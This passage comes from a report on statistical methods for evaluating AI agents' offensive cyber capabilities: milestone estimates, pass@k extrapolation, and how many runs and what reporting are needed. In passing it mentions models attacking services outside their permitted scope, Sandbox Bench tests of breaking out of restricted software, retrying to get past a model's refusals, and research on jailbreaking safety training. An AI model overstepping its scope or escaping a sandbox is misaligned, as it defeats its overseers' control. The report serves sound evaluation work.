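| Double then double | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

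Under strict grading, the milestone interval contained the measured success rate on every task except the agent script, which had only one success in 100 runs. The top of the interval for that task was 0.3%, and a task with a true success rate of 0.3% would still produce at least one success in 100 runs 26% of the time.

The starting points may also have affected the agent script estimate. Only seven samples completed the first step, so every sample of the second step continued from one of those seven. When the researchers started the second step from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, well above the 1% they had measured. Either kind of starting point can bias the estimate, since a few of the agent's own attempts may be unusually poor and a human solution may be unusually good.

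Under outcome grading, the measured rate was above the milestone interval on seven of the ten tasks and inside it on the other three. Two of the seven were so close to the interval that chance could explain the gap. On the Collatz task, for example, the measured rate was 76% and the interval ended at 75.3%. On the scavenger hunt and freon tasks, by contrast, about a third of all runs on each reached the right final answer without the agent submitting the right value at every step.

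An agent can solve a task without passing every milestone by working in a different order, skipping a step, or completing a step without reporting it. On one task, the milestones were written for a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. The milestone method therefore estimates the chance of succeeding by the planned route, which can be much lower than the overall chance of success.

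Attackers also don't have to follow a planned route. A milestone estimate built around the intended flaws in ExploitGym would have missed the 69 flags that Mythos Preview captured through other flaws. The Zero Energy range has no planned route, so it has no agreed list of steps whose success rates could be multiplied. The method suits tasks that leave the agent little choice of route, such as a puzzle in which it can't decrypt a file until it has recovered the key.

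The experiment provides little evidence about the rare successes for which Phuong and colleagues designed the method. Nine of the ten tasks had success rates of 25% or more under outcome grading. On the agent script, the only task with a low rate, the milestone estimate was 30 times too low. Checking the method on a task with a 0.1% success rate would take thousands of full runs, which the method is meant to avoid.

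### Copying the promising runs

A related approach keeps most of the savings without requiring a fixed route. When a run reaches a promising point, such as obtaining valid login details, the evaluator saves the state of the agent and its environment and runs ten continuations from there. Each continuation that succeeds counts as a tenth of a success. A run that succeeds without reaching that point counts in full. The total divided by the number of original runs is an unbiased estimate of the success rate, whichever point the evaluator chooses.

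Suppose 20% of runs obtain the login details and 2% of continuations from there succeed, so the success rate is 0.4%. With 100 original runs, about 20 reach the copying point, and continuing each of them ten times instead of once adds 180 continuations. The relative standard error is 53%, compared with 94% for 280 full runs. The improvement is smaller if some runs are much more likely than others to succeed from the copying point, because all ten continuations will fail if a run has no chance of success from there.

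Højmark and colleagues recommended that evaluators adapt methods of this kind, such as weighted ensemble sampling, which repeatedly copies promising runs and thins out the rest. They also noted that the milestone method resembles subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate how often structures fail. *SCARCE* (2026) has applied subset simulation to attacks on models' safety training. For a cyber range, the practical difficulty is saving and restoring the whole simulated network each time a run reaches the copying point.

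### Letting an expert choose the next move

If the agent never gets past some step, the milestone estimate is zero. Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N for such cases. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluator samples N possible replies and ranks them from most to least likely according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first reply that seems to make progress, and the run continues from there. If the expert picks the reply at rank i, the estimated success rate is multiplied by

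1 / (i(i + 1))

The factor is 1/2 for the first reply on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over all possible ranks, the factors add up to 1, so they work like a prior on where the first useful reply will be. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent needed and the lower the estimate.

The factor can never exceed 1/2, so ten first choices in a row give an estimate of 1/1,024, or 0.1%, even for a task that the agent always completes. In the experiment's simplest task, the model repeatedly doubles a number over eight steps. Its measured success rate was 96%, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%, which matches eight first choices in a row (1/256).

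Højmark and colleagues sampled 16 replies at each step and averaged three assisted runs per task. Every estimate was below the rate measured under outcome grading, usually by a factor of ten or more. The estimates also ranked the tasks poorly. For example, the freon task, which GPT-4o solved in 91% of runs, got a lower estimate than the agent script task, which GPT-3.5 solved in 3%.

They also argued that no conversion table could correct the estimates. An evaluator can add a trivial step to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end. The success rate hardly changes, but the estimate halves. With enough trivial steps, the easy task has the same estimate as a very hard one, so an evaluator can't tell from the estimate which task it came from.

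The factors make more sense for a single hard step. Suppose 1% of the agent's replies would make progress and they are scattered randomly through the ranking. A list of 16 replies contains a useful one 15% of the time, and the factor then averages about 6%. If evaluators count runs without a useful reply as zero, the overall average is 0.9%, close to the true 1%. But Højmark and colleagues left failed runs out of the average, because a probability of zero would correspond to infinite help. Their method would therefore estimate 6% for this step. Expert best-of-N can thus overestimate the success rate on one hard step, although it can underestimate the rate on a long string of easy ones.

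The expert can get a better estimate by counting how many of the sampled replies make progress and using that share as the step's success rate. When the researchers tried this on the same ten tasks, most estimates came much closer to the measured rates, although the estimate for the freon task was still only 24%. Estimates can be low partly because counting treats every rejected reply as a dead end, while agents sometimes recover from a bad move. Counting also takes a lot of work, because an expert has to judge every reply at every step of every run.

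### Credit for partial progress

Partial credit takes less effort to measure, because evaluators only have to record how far ordinary runs get. On Cybench, Zhang and colleagues reported the share of intermediate questions the agent answered correctly and the share of flags it captured with and without those questions. The table shows results for four models from 2024, with one attempt per task.

| Model | Questions answered | Flags, with questions | Flags, without questions |
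|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 46.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.9% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36.8% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 17.5% | 12.5% |

When models were given the intermediate questions, the one that answered the most captured the fewest flags, while GPT-4o answered the fewest and captured the most. The flag counts differ by only one to three of the 40 tasks, so this reversal may be partly luck. Still, the result shows that a model can be good at the intermediate questions without being good at finishing the task.

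The questions also change the task. In MOTP, the login puzzle, the second question asks which file contains the flaw, and the third names that file. GPT-4o got the second question wrong but still captured the flag. A milestone estimate that required a correct answer to every question in order would have counted that run as a failure.

Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, gave no such hints. Their benchmark, DeepRed, has ten CTF challenges, each a complete virtual machine that the agent attacks from another machine. They divided each challenge into checkpoints based on a published solution, such as getting a first foothold or gaining administrator access. They ran ten models three times on each challenge, with at most 60 steps per run. To score the logs, one language model summarised each run and another decided which checkpoints the agent had reached.

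In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag on any of the ten challenges, so every agent's success rate would have been zero. The checkpoint scores ranged from 5% for Nemotron-3 Nano to 35% for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and also showed where the agents got stuck. Most progress came in the first 20 steps, after which agents tended to repeat failed commands or start over. Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded models above a price limit, so the scores don't show what the strongest models of the time could do.

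The scores depend heavily on the models that read the logs. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Pairs of human raters reached 0.78, and the best automatic combination of summariser and judge reached 0.72 against the humans. The same judge with a poor summariser scored −0.26, worse than chance, because the summaries left out the evidence needed for a correct judgement.

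A checkpoint score alone can't be converted into a chance of success. Two agents can both score 40% on a five-step task even though one always completes the first two steps and never the third, while the other completes the whole task in 40% of runs and no steps in the rest. If all five steps were equally hard, a score of 35% would imply that the agent completes each step it reaches about 67% of the time and the whole task about 13% of the time. But the last steps of an attack may well be the hardest, as the missing flags in DeepRed suggest.

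Evaluators also can't estimate a small success rate from these logs by multiplying step rates. Suppose that, of 100 full runs, 40 complete step one, 10 of those complete step two and none complete step three. The product of the step rates is 40/100 × 10/40 × 0/10, which reduces to 0/100, the share of runs that finished. The milestone method provides more information only because evaluators start extra runs from the later starting points.

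### Predicting pass@k from fewer than k runs

The other family of shortcuts extrapolates from unmodified runs. An evaluator might make 16 runs on each task in a suite and want to predict pass@100 or pass@1,000. The subset estimate can't do this because it needs at least k runs per task.

The simplest method is log-log regression. The evaluator calculates pass@k for every k up to the number of runs, plots the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of k, and extends a straight line through the points. Kazdan and colleagues found that the line can rise above 100%. For example, a line through Brown and colleagues' two SWE-bench Lite scores passes 100% at about 3,200 samples and reaches 130% at 10,000. The type of curve Brown and colleagues used can't exceed 100% and gives 76% at 10,000.

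Kazdan and colleagues listed further faults in the regression. It treats the points as independent, although they come from the same runs. For a task with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimate at every other k. The regression also gives every point the same weight, although some points have much larger errors than others. With 100 runs on a task with a 1% success rate, the standard error is 1 percentage point for pass@1 and 48 points for pass@100. The power law also usually holds only at large k, so a line fitted at small k may have the wrong slope.

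Kazdan and colleagues instead modelled the success rates of the tasks. They assumed that the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the family that also serves as a prior in Bayesian intervals. The chance of c successes in N runs on a randomly chosen task is then

C(N, c) × B(c + a, N − c + b) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, a standard integral. This is the beta-binomial distribution. The evaluator finds the values of a and b that make the observed success counts most likely, and the prediction follows:

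pass@k = 1 − b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

For example, if the best fit is a = 0.2 and b = 1.8, pass@1 is 10%. The predicted pass@k is 34% at k = 10, 57% at k = 100 and 73% at k = 1,000.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on stored results from earlier studies, which had recorded 10,000 attempts at each problem. The problems came from competitive programming, school competition mathematics, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 from a small sample of the attempts, then compared the predictions with the score from all 10,000 attempts per problem. In their main comparison, each method had 10,000 attempts in total for 128 problems, or about 78 per problem if spread evenly.

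The beta-binomial predictions were the most accurate on all three kinds of problem. Log-log regression did worst and often predicted scores above 100%. An earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorted the observed rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution, consistently predicted scores that were too low at large k. For some models, the beta-binomial method's mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical error was less than about a third as large.

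Their one table of exact errors comes from an artificial suite of 64 problems with four runs each. The beta-binomial fit predicted pass@1,000 with a typical error of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 17 points for the binned method. But a method that assumes a beta distribution should do well on this suite, because the success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is itself a beta distribution (a = b = 1), and the true score was about 99.9%.

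None of the data came from agents on CTF tasks. A fit of this kind also needs many tasks, and a cyber range is usually a single task, so there is no spread of success rates to model.

A different kind of extrapolation forecasts the worst case across many different prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each test prompt. It then used extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs, to predict how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts, fitting the growth to the ten highest values. Forecasts for up to 90,000 prompts from at most 1,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the misses were large enough to bring the average error to a factor of about 50. The method is hard to apply to cyber tasks because it forecasts across prompts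 instead of repeated runs of one task, and because the paper mostly calculated the probabilities directly from the model's output, which evaluators can't do for a long run with tools.

### Tasks that no number of attempts would solve

A beta distribution assigns zero probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so the fitted model implies that every task is solvable. With a = 0.2 and b = 1.8, the predicted score is 93% after a million attempts and continues towards 100%. Like the power law, the model can't describe a suite whose score levels off because some tasks are impossible. Wallace and colleagues used a curve with the same limitation to estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to reach 75%. If more than a quarter of their challenges were impossible for the model, it could not reach 75% with any number of attempts.

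A small sample can't show whether such tasks exist. Suppose an evaluator makes 16 runs on each of 40 tasks, and the model solves 32 of them and never solves the other eight. If each of the eight has a success rate of 0.1% per run, there is still an 88% chance that all 128 of their runs fail, which is the same result the evaluator would see if the tasks were impossible. Assuming the model would always solve the other 32 within 10,000 runs, the suite's pass@10,000 is 80% if the eight are impossible and practically 100% if their success rate is 0.1%.

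*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) points out that n runs per task determine only the first n moments of the distribution of task success rates p, meaning the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. Any two distributions that share these averages give each success count the same probability, so adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't help distinguish them.

Two task suites can have the same expected results over two runs per task but very different pass@1,000. In one suite, half the tasks are impossible and half have a success rate of 30%. In the other, success rates follow a beta distribution with a = 0.7 and b = 3.97. On average, both suites produce no successes on 74.5% of tasks, one success on 21% and two on 4.5%. But pass@1,000 is 50% in the first suite and 98% in the second.

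Kazdan and colleagues acknowledged that their predictions may not converge to the true score when success rates don't follow a beta distribution. They tested the method on an artificial suite in which half the problems had a 30% success rate and half were impossible. When runs were spread evenly across the problems, the predicted pass@1,000 was too high and improved only slowly with more runs. They also tested a version of the statistical model that adds a separate share of impossible tasks. This version doesn't assume that every task is solvable, but the evaluator still has to estimate the share, and 16 straight failures are almost as likely on a task with a 0.1% success rate as on an impossible one.

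An extrapolated score therefore needs a range that covers both possibilities. In the 40-task example, the low end comes from treating the eight unsolved tasks as impossible. The high end comes from assigning each one the highest success rate consistent with its 16 failures, which is 17% and makes success within 100 attempts almost certain. The range for pass@100 is then roughly 80% to 100%, and only more runs on those eight tasks can narrow it.

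### Where to spend the runs

If extra runs are most useful on certain tasks, an evaluator should not spread them evenly. For a single task, the variance of the estimated pass@k is roughly k² p(1 − p)^(2k−1) divided by the number of runs. Kazdan and colleagues showed that the error on the suite's score is smallest when the number of runs on each task is proportional to the square root of the part that depends on the task:

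√( p(1 − p)^(2k−1) )

This is largest where p(1 − p)^(2k−1) is largest. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 1/p = (2k − 1)/(1 − p), so the peak is at

p = 1/(2k)

Tasks with a 5% success rate need the most runs for pass@10, and tasks with a 0.5% success rate need the most for pass@100. The model will almost certainly solve much easier tasks within k attempts and fail much harder ones, so small errors in their estimated success rates hardly affect the score. The table gives the ideal number of runs for each success rate, relative to the maximum.

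| Success rate | For pass@10 | For pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 0.5% | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.00 |

For pass@1, the formula reduces to √(p(1 − p)), which peaks at a success rate of 50%. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, and *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) applies it to language models. If half of a suite's tasks have a 50% success rate and half have a 2% rate, the ideal split of runs lowers the variance of the average by about 24% compared with equal numbers of runs. An evaluator who wants both pass@1 and pass@100 from the same budget has to compromise, because the tasks that need the most runs for one estimate need few for the other.

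Nobody knows the success rates in advance, so Kazdan and colleagues gave each new run to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. Suppose the model solves 39 tasks in a suite 30% of the time and never solves the 40th. Out of 640 runs, it takes about 130 to get a first success on each of the 39, and the remaining 510 or so all go to the 40th. Those runs all fail, so the upper limit on that task's success rate is about 0.6%, compared with 17% if every task had 16 runs.

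The rule helps less when many tasks are hard. If 20 of the 40 tasks are unsolvable, each of those gets about 29 runs under the rule, and the upper limit falls only from 17% to 10%. Kazdan and colleagues also found, in artificial data, that the rule helped most when there were a few very hard problems among many easy ones and made little difference when most problems were hard. Security suites chosen to challenge the newest models are likely to consist mostly of hard tasks.

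The rule can also waste runs, because it never stops sampling an impossible task, while the ideal allocation would give such a task no runs. After 285 failures, pass@10 is already limited to 10%, and an evaluator who only needs pass@10 may learn more by spending the next run on another task. The same failures barely constrain pass@1,000, so an evaluator who needs that estimate has reason to continue.

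Evaluators also can't reuse the counts from this rule for other scores. A task may get no more runs after its first success, which makes its observed rate too high on average. The beta-binomial fit accounts for this because it uses the whole record of successes and attempts, but the plain average and the subset estimate do not.

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* avoids the bias in pass@1 estimates by working in two stages. Every task first gets the same small number of runs, and the evaluator uses the results to divide the remaining runs among the tasks. The evaluator then averages each stage's results separately and combines the two averages using weights fixed before testing.

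## Choosing the number of runs

Published cyber evaluations typically use between three and 30 runs per task. OpenAI made 16 runs per CTF task when it tested GPT-5.2. It has since retired that suite as saturated, and it made four or five runs per task on two of the newer suites in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic used 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks that Zhang and colleagues collected. According to a third-party summary, it made 30 runs per task for models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and ten for Claude Mythos Preview. It made five runs per task on two newer suites in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI makes five attempts at each of its shorter tasks and ten runs on each cyber range.

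The last column of the table gives the lowest success rate at which each sample has a 95% chance of including at least one success.

| Evaluator and suite | Runs per task | Score | Limit per run | Lowest rate likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Cybench (40 tasks) | 3 | pass@3 | 120,000 tokens | 63% |
| OpenAI, SRE-Bench (262) | 4 | pass@1 and pass@4 | – | 53% |
| OpenAI, ExploitBench (41) | 5 | partial credit over all five | – | 45% |
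| Anthropic, Firefox 147 (50) | 5 | share of runs that succeed | – | 45% |
| AISI, narrow tasks (70) | 5 | average success rate | 2.5 million tokens | 45% |
| AISI, The Last Ones (1) | 10 | average steps completed | 100 million tokens | 26% |
| Anthropic, Cybench (35), Mythos Preview | 10 | pass@1 | – | 26% |
| OpenAI, CTF tasks, GPT-5.2 | 16 | pass@12 | – | 17% |
| Anthropic, Cybench (35), earlier models | 30 | pass@1 | – | 9.5% |

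A model that solves a task 40% of the time still has an 8% chance of failing it in all of five runs. Five runs per task are therefore much too few to show that a model can't do a particular task. They can still measure a suite's average quite well, because all 350 runs on AISI's 70 tasks contribute to it.

The number of runs is also hard to interpret without knowing the token limit for each run. A single run on The Last Ones can use over 800 times as many tokens as a run in the original Cybench tests.

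### From a decision to a number of runs

The number of runs needed depends on the decision that the result will inform, because showing that an ability exists takes far fewer runs than showing that it doesn't. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes the ability to develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. As part of its assessment, OpenAI gave Astra a browser to attack. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took 12 more hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. One success like this is enough to show that the model can attack that browser at all. If a model succeeds on its first run, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its success rate is already 5%.

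Claims that a model lacks an ability are harder to support than claims that it has one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers and noted that it had not yet seen novel offensive capability from the model. The strength of such a statement depends on how thoroughly evaluators searched for the capability.

The next step is to decide which attacker matters and how many attempts they could make. Suppose the attacker works in private and will make A attempts at one task, and the evaluator wants to rule out an even chance of at least one success. The test must then rule out the success rate p that satisfies (1 − p)^A = 0.5. For 35 attempts, p is about 2%, and ruling out 2% takes 149 runs without a success.

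The evaluator needs (1 − p)^N = 0.05 for the same p. Taking logarithms of both conditions and dividing one by the other gives

N = A × ln(0.05) / ln(0.5) ≈ 4.3 × A

The evaluator needs about 4.3 times as many runs as the attacker. To rule out even a 10% chance that the attacker succeeds, the evaluator needs 28 times as many.

The same ratio determines the price. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token range run costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The table assumes an attacker with $3,000 to spend.

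| Model | Attacker's runs | Rate that gives an even chance | Evaluator's runs | Evaluator's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 2.0% | 152 | $12,900 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65 | 1.1% | 281 | $12,900 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2,521 | 0.03% | 10,900 | $13,000 |

(The first row has 152 runs instead of 149 because the exact rate is 1.96%.) The evaluator's bill is about 4.3 times the attacker's budget whatever a run costs, because a cheaper model lets the attacker try more often and the evaluator then has to look for a rarer success. If an attacker has $1 million to spend on one target, testing a single task would cost the evaluator $4.3 million. Few evaluators could pay that, so most would have to make a weaker claim.

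This calculation assumes that the attacker only repeats the same run and pays the same prices as the evaluator. It also leaves out time, which may be a tighter limit than cost for 10,900 range runs.

### One task or twenty

Ruling out a 2% success rate on each task in a 20-task suite takes 20 × 149 = 2,980 runs. The cost depends heavily on the model. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports the cost of runs on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview cost about $36,428 for 122 runs, or $299 each, and GPT-5.5 cost about $3,075 for 123 runs, or $25 each. At those prices, 149 runs on one task would cost about $44,500 with Mythos Preview and $3,700 with GPT-5.5. All 2,980 runs would cost about $890,000 with Mythos Preview and $74,500 with GPT-5.5.

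Pooling runs across tasks can hide a task that the model sometimes solves. Suppose an evaluator saves money by making only eight runs on each of the 20 tasks, and all 160 runs fail. The average success rate over the tasks is then below 1.9% at the 95% confidence level. But one task could still have a 20% success rate if the other 19 are impossible, and an attacker who needs only that skill would succeed once in five attempts on average. In that case, the average success rate over the tasks would be 1%, and all eight runs on the solvable task would fail 17% of the time.

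Pooling runs across tasks is reasonable when the goal is to estimate the average success rate, for example when the tasks are interchangeable samples of one skill. If success on any single task would be dangerous, each task needs its own 149 runs.

Whether 149 runs per task is enough also depends on how the evaluator words the claim. If all 2,980 runs fail, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that every task's success rate is below 2%. If even one task had a rate of 2% or higher, its 149 runs would have included a success at least 95% of the time.

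Suppose the model solves some of 20 tasks and the evaluator lists the others as having success rates below 2%. The evaluator then has up to 20 chances to make a false statement. If every task had a rate of exactly 2% and a 5% chance of going unsolved, at least one would be wrongly listed 64% of the time. Reducing the chance of error on each task from 5% to 0.25% keeps the overall chance of a false statement below 5%, but raises the number of runs per task to 297.

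When the full plan is too expensive, the evaluator can test fewer tasks or make a weaker claim about each. With 600 runs and no successes, the choices include:

| Tasks | Runs on each | Success rate ruled out on each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 300 | 1.0% |

The first row covers the most skills, but a success rate just below 9.5% would give an attacker nearly a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. The lower rows make sense if only a few tasks could change the decision. An evaluator who cuts tasks should keep those few and drop tasks that mostly test a skill another task covers.

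### Testing in stages

Many of the 2,980 runs would go to tasks that the model solves easily. A staged test avoids this by making a few runs on every task and continuing only on tasks where none succeeded. Suppose the first stage has ten runs on each of the 20 tasks, and the model solves 12 of the tasks at least once. The other eight get 139 more runs each, which brings the total for both stages to 1,312 runs.

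Dropping tasks this way doesn't weaken the claim about the rest, because each remaining task must still fail 149 times in a row before the evaluator can say that its success rate is below 2%.

The evaluator can also stop early if the money runs out, as long as every run so far has failed. After n straight failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), however the evaluator decided when to stop. For example, if the true rate is 2%, the limit doesn't fall below 2% until 149 runs in a row have failed, which happens less than 5% of the time under any stopping rule. This guarantee no longer applies once a run has succeeded, which is why extending the 299-run test after one success raised the error rate.

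A staged test distorts average success rates. Suppose the true rate is 5% on every task, and the evaluator stops after ten runs if a task has had at least one success. About 40% of tasks stop there, with an average observed rate of 12.5%. The others go on to 149 runs and average 4.7%. Averaging over all the tasks gives 7.8% instead of 5%. The simplest remedy is to calculate pass@1 from the first stage alone and use the later runs only for the upper limits.

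### Stopping after a success

Some evaluators may prefer to keep running a task until the model succeeds. This is an efficient way to show that the model can do the task, but one divided by the number of runs overestimates its success rate on average.

The success rate is still very uncertain after a single success. If the first success comes on run 40, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.06% to 9%.

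The unbiased alternative is to choose a number of successes r, at least 2, in advance, continue until the r-th success, and report (r − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of runs. The formula excludes the last run from both counts because the stopping rule guarantees that it is a success. With r = 3, if the third success comes on run 120, the estimate is 2/119, or 1.7%, while the naive 3/120 gives 2.5%.

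The chance that the r-th success comes on run N is C(N − 1, r − 1) p^r (1 − p)^(N−r). Multiplying this by the estimate, (r − 1)/(N − 1), turns C(N − 1, r − 1) into C(N − 2, r − 2). The product is p times the chance that the (r − 1)-th success comes on run N − 1. Those chances sum to 1 over all possible N, so the average estimate is p.

An unbiased estimate of the success rate can still be imprecise. If runs continue until the r-th success and successes are rare, the estimate's relative standard error is about 1/√(r − 2), which is 100% for r = 3 and 33% for r = 11. At a 2% success rate, reaching the eleventh success takes 550 runs on average.

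Sampling until the r-th success would never end if the task is impossible, so the evaluator also needs to cap the number of runs. With a cap of 500, they report (r − 1)/(N − 1) if the r-th success arrives on run N ≤ 500, and otherwise the number of successes divided by 500. This combined estimate is still unbiased.

### When fewer runs are enough

Anthropic cut its Cybench sample from 30 runs per task to 10 for a model that solved every task. If all 350 runs on the 35 tasks succeeded, the average failure rate is below 0.9%. With 30 runs per task, the limit would have been 0.3%, a difference that seems unlikely to affect any decision.

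The Firefox 147 test also shows that extra runs reduce the standard error more for a model that fails about half the time than for one that almost always succeeds. In this test, a model has to turn crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Anthropic made five runs on each of 50 groups of crashes. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of the 250 runs and the weaker Opus 5 in 131. With only two runs per group, the standard error would have risen from at most 0.9 percentage points to at most 1.4 for Mythos 5.1, and from 3.2 to 5.0 for Opus 5.

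An evaluator who needs to show that a model almost never fails a task can't use fewer runs just because the model succeeds every time, since ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Once a suite is saturated, additional runs are more useful on a different one. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Mythos Preview solved 83% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks at the first attempt. By September 2026, Anthropic had retired CyberGym as saturated. OpenAI found that Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting tested, perhaps partly because it had memorized old flaws. OpenAI then built a new version from flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff.

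Tasks that models still fail need more than a few runs, even on a saturated benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all four attempts at 82 of SRE-Bench's 262 challenges, but its success rate on any one of them could still be as high as 53%.

### More runs or better tests

Small samples can miss an ability that is about to become common. Five runs, for example, would almost certainly have missed Claude Opus 4.6's rare Firefox exploits. Missing an ability is worst when the decision to release a model can't be reversed. AISI points out that developers can't withdraw a model once they have released its weights, and that users can remove its safeguards. A developer who plans to release weights therefore has more reason to pay for a large sample than one who can restrict access later.

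Developers can run many tests when they want to measure a rare event. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Cyber, a model for authorised security work, would attack a service outside its permitted scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model avoided the service in 99.93% of tests, or 100% when it had safety instructions. If the first figure is a simple share of tests, it requires at least 1,334 tests, and the two scores could differ by a single run. The sample is still far larger than the five runs per task common in capability tests, although it is easier to test one behaviour many times than to run every task in a suite many times.

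More runs also take time and money that evaluators could spend on harder tasks or a stronger agent. A thousand runs of a badly configured agent give a precise success rate for an agent that a capable attacker wouldn't use. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better prompts, further training, longer runs or another scaffold might reveal more capability. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

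Evaluators can also use extra tokens for longer runs instead of more runs, as AISI did when comparing open and closed models. It repeated the comparison with a limit of 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, on 96 tasks instead of 70, and each open model still matched the same closed models. One run at the higher limit can use as many tokens as 20 runs at the lower limit, but adding runs at the lower limit would not have shown whether that limit had affected the result.

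It is usually better to improve the agent first, using a few runs per set-up, and then run it many times on the few tasks where repeated failures would justify relaxing a safeguard. Five runs on each of many tasks are often enough to track progress or compare models.

The large sample must consist of fresh runs. Suppose an evaluator tries ten scaffolds with five runs each, and all ten have a true success rate of 20%. On average, the best-scoring scaffold will show a success rate of 49%, because the evaluator picked the luckiest one.

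### What a report has to state

The most useful figures a report can include are the number of successes and the number of runs, N, for each task. Readers can use them to compute each task's pass@k for any k from 1 to N, along with an uncertainty interval.

Summary scores often can't replace run counts. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets in Sandbox Bench, its new test of breaking out of restricted software, but doesn't give the number of runs. That number is also missing for the Irregular suite, on which Astra averaged 59%. Astra solved nine of the suite's ten challenges at least once and never solved the tenth. Its success rate on the tenth could be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence) if Irregular made three runs, or 9.5% if it made 30.

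Readers also need the exact scoring rule. OpenAI and Anthropic both made five runs per flaw on ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 flags for progress towards a full exploit. OpenAI counts the flags captured across all five runs and gives full marks if any run achieves a full exploit. Anthropic counts the flags captured in three randomly chosen runs. If a model fully exploits a given flaw in 30% of runs, the chance of at least one full exploit is 83% in five runs and 66% in three.

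Anthropic also reports 222 full exploits in 410 runs, a total that combines two versions of the test. In one, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other, the software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early. The model averaged 11.80 flags in the first version and 12.61 in the second, so the extra prompting probably made only a modest difference. A pass@1 score should still be calculated from only one version.

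The same benchmark can change between reports. Cheng and colleagues reported 898 flaws in ExploitGym, while the September system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic list 869. OpenAI limited the tokens in each run but not the time, whereas Anthropic allowed two or six hours. A report therefore has to give the benchmark version, the limits on each run, the scaffold, the model version and any safeguards that were active.

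The verifier should also be on the list. Anthropic had the model under test judge whether its own ExploitGym exploits had used the intended flaw. OpenAI found that the public grader for another suite, SEC-bench Pro, often couldn't identify which flaw an attack had used, so OpenAI added a second agent to check.

Reports should also say when the evaluators decided to stop, and which runs they left out or repeated. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of its narrow tasks, AISI got past the refusals with a few more attempts. The score depends on whether the refused attempts count towards the five attempts.

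NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft of voluntary practices until 31 March 2026, and noted that consistent ways to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were only beginning to emerge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented NIST with researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents perform.

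NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agents from the scope of its best-practice document but says many of the practices apply to them. It refers evaluators to NIST's draft and a METR protocol for questions such as scaffold design and agent reliability. The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so evaluators can't use it to decide what a string of failures means.

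The regression models in NIST's separate statistical guidance also need results for each question, which nobody can recover from a published average.

The necessary record can be short. An evaluator might write that a task had no successes in 149 runs of up to 50 million tokens each, that they fixed the number of runs in advance, and that they replaced three further runs lost to a server fault. A reader can use this to calculate the 2% upper limit and the worst case, in which all three lost runs would have succeeded and the limit would be about 5%.
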